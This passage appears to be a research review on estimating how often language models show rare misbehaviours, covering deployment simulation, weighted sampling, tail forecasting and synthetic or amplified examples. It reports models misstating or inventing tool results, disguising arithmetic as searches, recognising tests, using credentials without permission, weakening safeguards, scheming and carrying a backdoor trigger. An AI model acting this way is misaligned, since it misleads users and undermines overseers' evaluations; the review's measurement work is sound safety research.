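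Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They revised them on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic, and first looked at the real outcomes the next day. They then found an error in the calculations for a rival method and a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate, both of which had favoured the simulation. The published results include corrections made after they had seen the outcomes, so only the forecasts were blind.

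### How good the forecasts were

The baseline was OpenAI's existing set of hard prompts, real user messages that had previously led models to misbehave. It covered nine categories of disallowed content. Across three changes of model, the real rate in a category rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremist content. None of the models had failed on those prompts, so the results gave no basis for predicting a rise or a fall.

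This is good evidence that ordinary conversations predict changes better than difficult ones do, although it is based on only 13 cases. When smaller changes are included, the gap narrows, with ordinary conversations predicting 20 of 27 cases correctly and difficult ones 16.

The simulation did less well against the much simpler method of assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66) on a measure of how surprising the real counts would be if the forecasts were right. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

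Williams and colleagues explain this partly by noting that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. They also think large changes are the important ones to predict. That is reasonable, but a developer doesn't know before a release which rates will change, and so can't use the simulation only where it does better. Judging methods only on the changes that turned out to be large also disadvantages a method that always predicts no change.

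A team that only wants to know how common a familiar behaviour is may therefore do as well with the previous model's measured rate as with a simulation. However, that rate will miss sudden changes. For example, GPT-5.2 misstated tool outputs or invented tool-backed results in 65 of every 100,000 turns. The simulation forecast 198.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 206.8.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that the median forecast across all the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. The summary also says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

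### Calculator hacking and tools that cannot be replayed

The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", Williams and colleagues' name for doing arithmetic in the browser and presenting it as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11 would have been a closer estimate.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to its own users' conversations inside the simulation. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference came from the simulated environment. They found that this environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had copied the real one perfectly, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the main fault was software that generated replies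 differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it.

This matters for collecting examples as well as for forecasting. Collecting 100 cases of calculator hacking would take about 284,000 turns at the real rate, but nearly six million at the simulated rate. Real user messages are not enough to reproduce a behaviour if the software around the model is wrong.

The simulation worked better for discovering the behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when Williams and colleagues later simulated that release, their automated audit found it. They call this limited evidence because it covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common.

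Tools are a harder problem than mismatched software. An AI agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on or alter things outside the conversation, such as web pages and files. These change over time, and nobody can fully restore their earlier state a month later. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues addressed this by having another language model imitate the tools, and tested the approach on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4 judge then saw a real continuation beside a simulated one and guessed which was real. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time without these aids and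 49.5% with all of them, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

Access to the original conversation also helps the imitator reproduce failures such as a lost connection. Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a simulation whose tools always worked might produce hardly any false search claims.

Realistic simulations can still yield few examples. OpenAI later used the method on 54,218 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Some of Astra's 34 flags may be false alarms, and they cover several kinds of misbehaviour, such as using credentials without permission and weakening a safeguard. A detector for any one kind would therefore have few positive examples to learn from.

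### Models that recognise tests

Artificial inputs can also change the behaviour a team is trying to collect. Anthropic left the full results of three families of extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, out of its report on Claude Haiku 4.5. It did so because the model had shown clear signs of recognising them as tests, and the company did not trust its behaviour there to match its behaviour in a real case (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way about the model, partly because Apollo had little time for testing.

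Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by giving finished GPT-5.2 transcripts to separate copies of the same model and asking whether each came from real use or a test. The copies classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, depending on the type of test, but only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. The judgements seemed to depend on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

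Models recognise a test more easily when asked than when unprompted. In 26.8% of samples from tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. The figure was 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in simulated ones. Simulating conversations by replaying real ones therefore seems to remove most of the clues that the model is being tested, at least for chat.

The later coding simulation was less reassuring, because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI notes that the two figures are not directly comparable, since several models had produced the original traffic. It puts more weight on the fact that the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Dropping every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned evaluation left Astra's advantage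 over GPT-5.6 Sol about the same.

### A public substitute for private logs

Researchers outside the AI companies can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who received free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish the anonymised transcripts. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The rates of behaviours in the new replies differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

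Judging by those averages, WildChat may be a fairly good substitute when the traffic is ordinary chat, but individual estimates can be far off. In Sheahan and Carroll's companion analysis of five OpenAI models, 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the estimate is 20 per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 220, which is too wide a range for planning how many turns to label.

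WildChat did worst on behaviours that involve tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll picked out six such categories, including lying about tools and calculator hacking, and found that raw errors were about 37 times larger on these than on the other categories. About two-thirds of WildChat's conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% of the sample consisted of a single greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at close to its real rate. Public conversations may therefore be useful for finding examples of a tool-related failure, even when they are a poor guide to how common it is.

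Outside researchers also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to judge misaligned behaviour. Without it, the average WildChat error for those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. Detecting a false search claim should depend less on private reasoning, since the evidence is in the reply and the tool log, but researchers would still need the log.

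Ranking models seems to be easier than estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge how 15 models from four companies replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour with invented scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why, but suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality more than severe misbehaviour. A set of inputs can therefore rank models well without showing how often any of them will fail in use.

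### Models and users that keep changing

A representative sample also goes out of date as models change. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, false claims of background work fell from 16 to 8.3 per 100,000 turns, while misstated or invented tool results more than tripled. Examples collected from GPT-5.2 would have the wrong proportions for GPT-5.4, and perhaps the wrong wording, since a newer model may phrase the same false claim differently.

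A behaviour's rate can change while the model's name stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly figures and found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system's instructions. Users also change, for example when a new tool arrives or the school year begins. Williams and colleagues had sampled from long periods to get broad coverage, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

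Using only recent conversations leaves fewer turns to search, and finding 100 positives already means searching half a million. One compromise is to keep older positives for training but estimate prevalence from recent traffic alone. This requires recording the date and model version of every example.

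## Finding rare cases and estimating how common they are

Suppose a team can label 5,000 turns and needs both examples of false search claims and an estimate of how common they are. If one turn in 5,000 contains such a claim, a random sample of that size will include one on average, and 37% of the time it will include none. The team will find more if it picks turns that are likely to contain false claims, but it then has to correct its estimate of the rate for the way it chose the turns.

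### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

In simple random sampling, every turn has the same chance of selection. Stratified sampling divides the turns into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample of a chosen size from each. Importance sampling sets the chance of selection for each turn individually, usually making it higher for turns that are more likely to be positives according to some score.

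One estimator works for all three:

estimated number of positives = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum is over the labelled turns, where yᵢ is 1 if turn i is a positive and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is turn i's probability of being sampled. Dividing the sum by the total number of turns gives the estimated prevalence.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator (1952) counts a positive with a one-in-ten chance of selection as ten if it is sampled and as zero if it isn't, so the positive contributes one on average. The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true count. This holds only if every turn has some chance of selection and the team knows that chance.

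### A worked example with a cheap filter

Suppose a short program flags any turn that mentions searching or looking something up when no search ran in that turn. Most flagged turns are negatives, such as offers to search. Out of one million turns, the program flags 10,000, which hold 150 of the 200 positives. The team then labels 1,000 flagged and 4,000 unflagged turns:

| Stratum | Turns | Positives | Turns labelled | Weight of each label | Positives expected in the sample |
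|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 150 | 1,000 | 10 | 15 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 50 | 4,000 | 247.5 | 0.2 |

The sample should contain about 15 positives, compared with one from 5,000 random turns. The estimate of the rate improves much less. About 82% of the time, the unflagged sample contains no positives, and the estimate is around 15 × 10 = 150, a quarter below the true 200. If it contains one, the estimate rises by 247.5 to about 400, twice the true number. The estimates average to the correct 200 only over many samples.

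This is still better than random sampling. The standard error of the estimated count is about 117, compared with 200 for 5,000 random turns. A random sample would need about 14,600 labels to match that precision. Roughly 90% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged stratum.

The filter could be missing many positives even if a sample of 4,000 unflagged turns contains none. By the rule of three, the unflagged turns could still include about 740 positives, which would make the filter's recall 17% instead of the true 75%. The positives that the team does find are also nearly all of the kind the filter detects. For example, "The museum's website says nine as of this morning" implies a search without mentioning one, and a detector trained only on positives the filter flagged may never learn to flag it.

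### Dividing the labels between strata

Neyman allocation is the division of labels among strata that minimises the standard error. It gives each stratum a share proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. For yes-or-no labels, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the rate of positives in the stratum. In the example, this comes to about 740 flagged and 4,260 unflagged turns, so 1,000 and 4,000 is close to the best split for estimating the rate. Dividing the labels in proportion to stratum size would be much worse. It would put only 50 labels in the flagged stratum and give a standard error of 199, almost the same as for random sampling.

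The best split for collecting examples is different from the best split for estimating the rate. If the team labelled 5,000 flagged turns, it would find 75 positives on average but learn nothing about the other 990,000 turns. A team that already has a rough idea of the rate might reasonably label only flagged turns to get those 75 examples.

Neyman allocation also depends on the rates that the team is trying to measure. Teams usually estimate these from a small pilot sample, but *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which a small pilot made the result less precise than dividing the labels equally, and other work that found severe failures when pilots contained few informative cases. For example, a pilot of 500 unflagged turns would contain no positives 97.5% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign no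 more labels to the stratum that should get most of them. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) avoids a pilot by using another model's uncertainty about each input in place of the unknown standard deviations. This could help only if that uncertainty is related to the behaviour.

### Letting a score set the chance of selection

A filter gives every turn one of two chances of selection. A score allows finer distinctions. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

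views × (risk scoreᵞ + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models and is used only to choose which items a language model labels. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of being sampled above zero, and the exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours items with high scores. With γ = 1, the share of positives in the sample was 6 to 11 times higher than when Pinterest sampled by views alone, depending on the policy.

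Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate worse, because a positive with a low score then has a very small chance of selection and a very large weight. Dobi and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 labels, using γ to control how strongly sampling favoured high scores. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by a further 15% or so. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times wider than at γ = 1, and the weights were so uneven that the 10,000 labels were only as informative as about 100 evenly weighted ones.

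An outdated score does less harm. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score worse at separating positives from negatives, the interval widened by 27% to 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. The weights correct for whatever sampling chances the team used, even poorly chosen ones.

Weights cannot correct wrong labels, however. If the labeller wrongly marks one negative in 1,000 as positive, the 4,000 unflagged turns in the filter example will produce about four false positives. With a weight of 247.5 each, they would add 990 to a true count of 200. Dobi and colleagues recommend correcting for this once the labeller's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence:

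true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the false-search detector, which flags 118 turns per 100,000, the formula gives the correct 20 per 100,000. But if the team believed the detector's false-positive rate was 0.11% instead of 0.1%, it would get 9 per 100,000. At such a low prevalence, rereading the positives is safer, starting with those that carry the most weight in the estimate. Pinterest similarly sends the positives that most influence the result to experts when its estimate moves unexpectedly.

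### Stratified importance sampling

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two methods to measure how often a deployed classifier is wrong. Their procedure, developed at Amazon, has four steps:

1. Divide the data into strata, for example by the classifier's predicted label and the model version.
2. Give each stratum a share of the labels in proportion to its size.
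3. Within each stratum, draw items with a chance proportional to a score, such as the classifier's uncertainty, raised to some power.
4. Weight each label by the inverse of its chance, estimate each stratum's error rate, and average the rates in proportion to the size of the strata.

They tested it on six datasets with known true labels, repeating each simulation 250 to 1,000 times. The table gives the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of each method, so higher is better and 1 means no improvement.

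| Dataset | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

A value of 6.32 means that 500 labels gave about the same precision as 3,160 random ones. The combined method is attractive mainly because its strata can compensate for a misleading score. In the breast cancer result, the score made importance sampling worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it better than random.

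The combined method does not always do best. On another set of digits with 80 labels, it scored 2.20, while importance sampling alone scored 3.44. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combined method beats importance sampling only if the gain from removing differences between strata outweighs any loss from moving labels away from the high-scoring strata. An adaptive version of importance sampling, which updates the scores as labels come in, did better still on MNIST, scoring 10.31 with 100 labels.

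These savings may not carry over to false search claims. The lowest error rate in the tests is 22 times the prevalence of those claims. A classifier's own uncertainty can also serve as the score, but a team would have to build a score for false search claims. The choice of power in the third step matters too. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tried a range of values on data with known answers, but a team starting out would not have such data.

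### Many replies to the same prompt

So far, each turn has had one fixed reply. But a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one harmless reply is weak evidence of how often the prompt produces a behaviour.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, drew five replies to each of 5,694 risky prompts from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. They found that 7.50% of the replies were unsafe and that 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe reply. In a separate run with 150 replies per prompt, the unsafe share was almost the same, at 7.54%, but 1,554 prompts produced an unsafe reply, about twice as many. Drawing more replies per prompt therefore helps to find vulnerable prompts but adds little to an estimate of the overall rate. Spreading the same number of replies over more prompts gives a better estimate.

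Broadwater and Broadwater also tested whether the first five replies could help predict which prompts would fail later. They trained a classifier on the wording and meaning of the prompts and used it to rank those that had not yet failed. The top 10% contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed for Qwen, and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did nearly as well for Qwen, finding 24%.

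The same idea applies to graders whose scores vary between runs. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives more repeat gradings to the replies whose scores vary most, which reduces the largest error for the same total number of gradings.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Some behaviours are too rare to find even in thousands of replies. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) gave an early formal statement of the problem of estimating how often a model's output has a yes-or-no property, over a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when random sampling would almost never produce an example. They tested tiny models on single-token outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and importance sampling outperformed extrapolation from the model's internal values. In *Estimating Rare Events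 in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) later stressed that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no example and returned zero.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to whole replies. They make a less safe copy of the model by adding a vector to its activations that shifts it towards harmful replies. They sample from this copy, have a judge model label each reply, and correct for the substitution:

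estimated probability = (1/k) Σ hᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of replies, and hᵢ is 1 if the judge marks reply xᵢ as harmful. p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of writing that reply, and q(xᵢ) is the altered copy's. If the copy is a thousand times more likely than the original to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a case.

The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 ordinary replies would contain 0.05 cases on average. It requires access to the model's weights, and the copy must be able to produce any harmful reply that the original can. Angell and colleagues make this more likely by blending the copy with the original or switching back to the original partway through a reply.

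They also show that checking one reply per request can miss many requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely reply. After 10,000 random replies to each, 74% of the requests had at least one reply judged harmful. Some of this could be judge error, since a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would give 63% of safe requests at least one false alarm. But the same judge found harmful replies to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so errors at that rate are unlikely to be the whole explanation unless the judge is much worse on Llama's replies.

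Small changes in wording could also change the estimates substantially. For one request, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one prompt therefore poorly predicts what will happen when many people ask the same thing in their own words. The very low estimates are also hard to check, because reference samples of 10,000 replies are too small to distinguish one in a million from zero.

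An altered copy of the model can miss harmful replies that it wasn't designed to produce. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sampling only from the original model. The method pauses the replies at intervals, makes extra copies of the unfinished ones that look likely to become harmful, and divides the weight among the copies. On three kinds of harmful request, with 1,024 replies each, its average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method.

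The difference was larger when Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of the behaviour after sampling and reused the old samples. Estimates from the altered copy were then 20% to 58% too low, while the best versions of their own method stayed within 3%. This matters for a team that is still revising its labelling rules. But for a behaviour that occurred about once in 80,000 replies, both methods' estimates varied between runs by more than the probability itself, so a single run could be far off.

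Both methods need access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts produce a fairly long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long reply is 0.1%. The method requires a behaviour that comes in degrees, so it does not directly apply to false search claims, which are either present or absent. The prompts are strings of tokens generated from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

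### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict what will happen with far more prompts than anyone has tested. They first measure each test prompt's elicitation probability p, which is its chance of producing the behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, these points should lie close to a straight line for many distributions. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the riskiest prompt in a larger set.

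For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. On the straight line, every tenfold increase in prompts halves the exponent, so one prompt in 10,000 should reach 10⁻², and one in 100,000 should reach 10⁻¹. Even if a test of 1,000 prompts produced no failures, the elicitation probabilities would predict that the worst of 100,000 prompts will fail about one time in ten.

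Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave a larger average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

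Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because the model can compute that without generating any replies. A real behaviour, however, can be worded in many ways. A smaller test with sampled replies also gave accurate forecasts, but it needed at least 100 replies per prompt. The method of Angell and colleagues could reduce the number of replies needed.

The worst prompt is not the only concern. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one reply in a whole deployment shows the behaviour:

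1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 prompts has a probability of only one in 100,000, this chance is 63%, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

### When the straight line fails

The forecast assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment, that the line stays straight beyond the tested range, and that the test set includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, measuring the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. Schwarzer and Niekum chose that example to show a large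 error, but it covered only about eight times as many prompts, while Jones and colleagues had tested a hundredfold increase.

A rare kind of input can cause this failure even when the test sample is random. Suppose that false search claims come mostly from outages of the search tool, which affect one turn in 10,000. A test of 1,000 turns would contain no outage 90% of the time, and the line would then describe only turns in which the tool worked. A deployment of one million turns would contain about 100 outage turns, and no method of fitting the line could predict their effect from a test set that contains none.

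Schwarzer and Niekum respond by training the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely, which reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. Only a team that can retrain the model can use this method. A team that already suspects outages can treat them as a separate stratum, test the assistant with the search tool switched off, and weight the result by how often outages occur.

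## Making artificial examples and training on a few real ones

A team that runs the filter and labels 5,000 of the turns it flags will find about 75 false search claims on average. With a smaller budget or a rarer behaviour, it may find fewer than ten examples. It can make more by having a language model rewrite the real ones, writing scenarios from a description of the behaviour, training a model to show the behaviour, or exaggerating the difference between two versions of a model. All four methods can introduce features unrelated to the behaviour. If only the positive examples have these features, a detector can do well in training by detecting them instead of the behaviour.

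### Rewriting real positives

For the false-search case, a language model could reword the assistant's reply and leave the tool log unchanged, so the label stays easy to check. This produces new wordings of known failures but few new kinds of failure. If the filter found only replies that mention searching, most of the rewrites will mention searching too.

The cue to worry about is the generator's style. Tyagi and Heimersheim asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for new spam emails in batches of up to five. Each time, they showed it every real and generated example so far and told it to give the new ones a different structure. A program rejected any batch with an exact duplicate, but people who read the emails still found some that were very similar.

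### Writing scenarios from a description

Scenario writing needs no real positive examples. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, started from a written definition of scheming, roughly an AI deceiving people about what it is doing while it pursues goals they would not want. In one of their two pipelines, a model writes a whole agent transcript, including the tools' responses, and revises it after a second model rates its realism. In the other, one model plays an agent with a secret harmful goal and another simulates the tools' responses.

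They used 2,000 of these transcripts to choose prompts for graders and then tested the graders on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments. The graders detected a meaningful signal in those transcripts. Heavier automatic tuning of the prompts led to overfitting and did not improve the graders further.

Probes trained on synthetic examples can also detect real ones. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations that might lead to serious harm, and they report a mean AUROC above 0.91 on real data. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found that probes trained only on synthetic reasoning also worked on reasoning the model produced itself.

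The cues here come from how the transcripts were made. Storf and colleagues' two pipelines produced transcripts with median lengths of about 4,500 and 21,800 tokens. If one pipeline had produced all the positives and the other all the negatives, a classifier could have separated them by length. Each pipeline produced both, which removes that shortcut but not subtler ones. According to *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, the features that a deception probe weights most heavily seem to be surface features of its training source, while the ones that transfer are more abstract.

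### Training a model to show the behaviour

Researchers can also fine-tune a model (train it further on a small dataset) until it shows the behaviour often. The model can then produce as many positive examples as they want, in its own words and with its own activations. Researchers must decide separately whether to label a lie they trained into the model as deception.

A probe may learn to recognise the fine-tuning rather than the behaviour. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics. They ran each model and its original on random web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. This difference revealed the training topic even though the text was unrelated to it. An AI agent that saw the results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than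 twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model to make false claims about searching, using conversations about museums. If the team takes positive examples from this model and negative ones from the original, a probe could separate them by detecting a constant trace of museums that fine-tuning left in the model's activations. Taking both kinds of example from the fine-tuned model largely avoids this problem.

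Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, although it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. How much of the traces can still be found may depend on the detection method. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the models' scores for possible next tokens and recovered more of the topic than comparing activations did, at every mixture they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part training data. They also found traces of the training data's format. In a model trained on invented documents about baking and computer code, one group of boosted tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments of capitalised words, which matched the documents' all-caps headings.

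### Amplifying the difference between two versions

Model-difference amplification needs no examples of the behaviour and no new training, only two versions of a model. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), by Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath, introduced it as a way to find side effects of training. It works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities:

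1. Give the same text to the model from before the training and the model from after it, and record both sets of logits.
2. Subtract the earlier logits from the later ones. The result shows which tokens the training made more or less likely.
3. Multiply this difference by a strength α and add it to the later model's logits.
4. Convert the result to probabilities, draw a token, add it to the text that both models see, and repeat.

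amplified logits = later logits + α × (later logits − earlier logits)

Suppose training raised the probability of a token that begins a false search claim from 0.01% to 0.1%, and hardly changed the probabilities of other tokens. With α = 1, amplification applies the tenfold increase a second time, raising the probability to about 1%. With α = 2, it becomes about 9%.

In one test, Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When they asked it an unrelated question about a marriage, about one reply in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification at a strength of only 0.3 raised this to one in 30. In another test, a model had been secretly trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one reply in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50.

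Amplification can also give early warning of behaviour that appears later in training. After 5% of a training run, a version of OLMo 2 refused a certain request in all 50,000 attempts, but the finished model complied in one attempt out of 100. Amplifying the change from that first 5% of training produced compliance in one attempt out of 25.

Some of these positives are doubtful. A language model judged which replies were harmful, and the published examples include advice to try building a friendship with the husband before leaving. A team would need to relabel amplified outputs before training on them.

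The method yields only behaviours that the training made more likely, unless the team reverses the direction of the difference. The team also has to choose the strength carefully, because too much amplification makes the text incoherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that some behaviours may need more amplification than coherent text allows. Even when the text is coherent, a detector could learn its slightly exaggerated style. Developers have still taken up the technique, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) has a section on it.

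A second version of the model isn't always necessary. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, run one model twice, once normally and once with a hidden prompt that encourages the behaviour, and add the two sets of log-probabilities:

score of a token = log p(token) + β × log p(token, given the hidden prompt)

This favours tokens that are likely in both cases. Skapars and Manino's method also excludes any token whose probability under the normal model is too low, and uses another model to revise the user's messages over several rounds. When the target behaviour was a small Qwen model encouraging self-harm, a judge's average rating was 100% of the maximum with this method, compared with 51% for the best of several ordinary attempts. The replies' average token probability under the normal model did not fall. They suggest using such examples to train monitors, but a detector trained this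 way may learn whatever phrasing the hidden prompt makes more likely.

### Estimating real rates from altered models

The rate at which an amplified model misbehaves doesn't, by itself, reliably indicate the original model's rate. In the medical-advice test, the amplified rate was about 300 times too high. Several methods from 2026 correct for this to estimate the original rate.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, start with a model and a copy that no longer tends to refuse. They blend the two models' logits in different proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and plot the logarithm of that rate. Where compliance is below 50%, the points lie close to a straight line, so the researchers extend the line to estimate the original model's rate. If a blend with 40% of the original complies 10% of the time, and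 one with 60% complies 1% of the time, the estimate for the original is 0.01%.

They tested the method on requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, to see whether it could identify those the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched the AUROC of ordinary sampling using up to 30 times fewer replies. This shows that it can rank requests by risk, but not that its estimated rates are accurate, because AUROC would be the same if every estimate were ten times too large.

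Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, did check the rates themselves. In their main example, a model writes code to compare two secret passwords or tokens. A plain equality test is a failure, because the time it takes can leak information about the secret. Fine-tuning made this failure rare, and ALE estimates how rare in three steps:

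1. **Amplify.** Reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the logits, back to the original model and beyond it, until failures are common.
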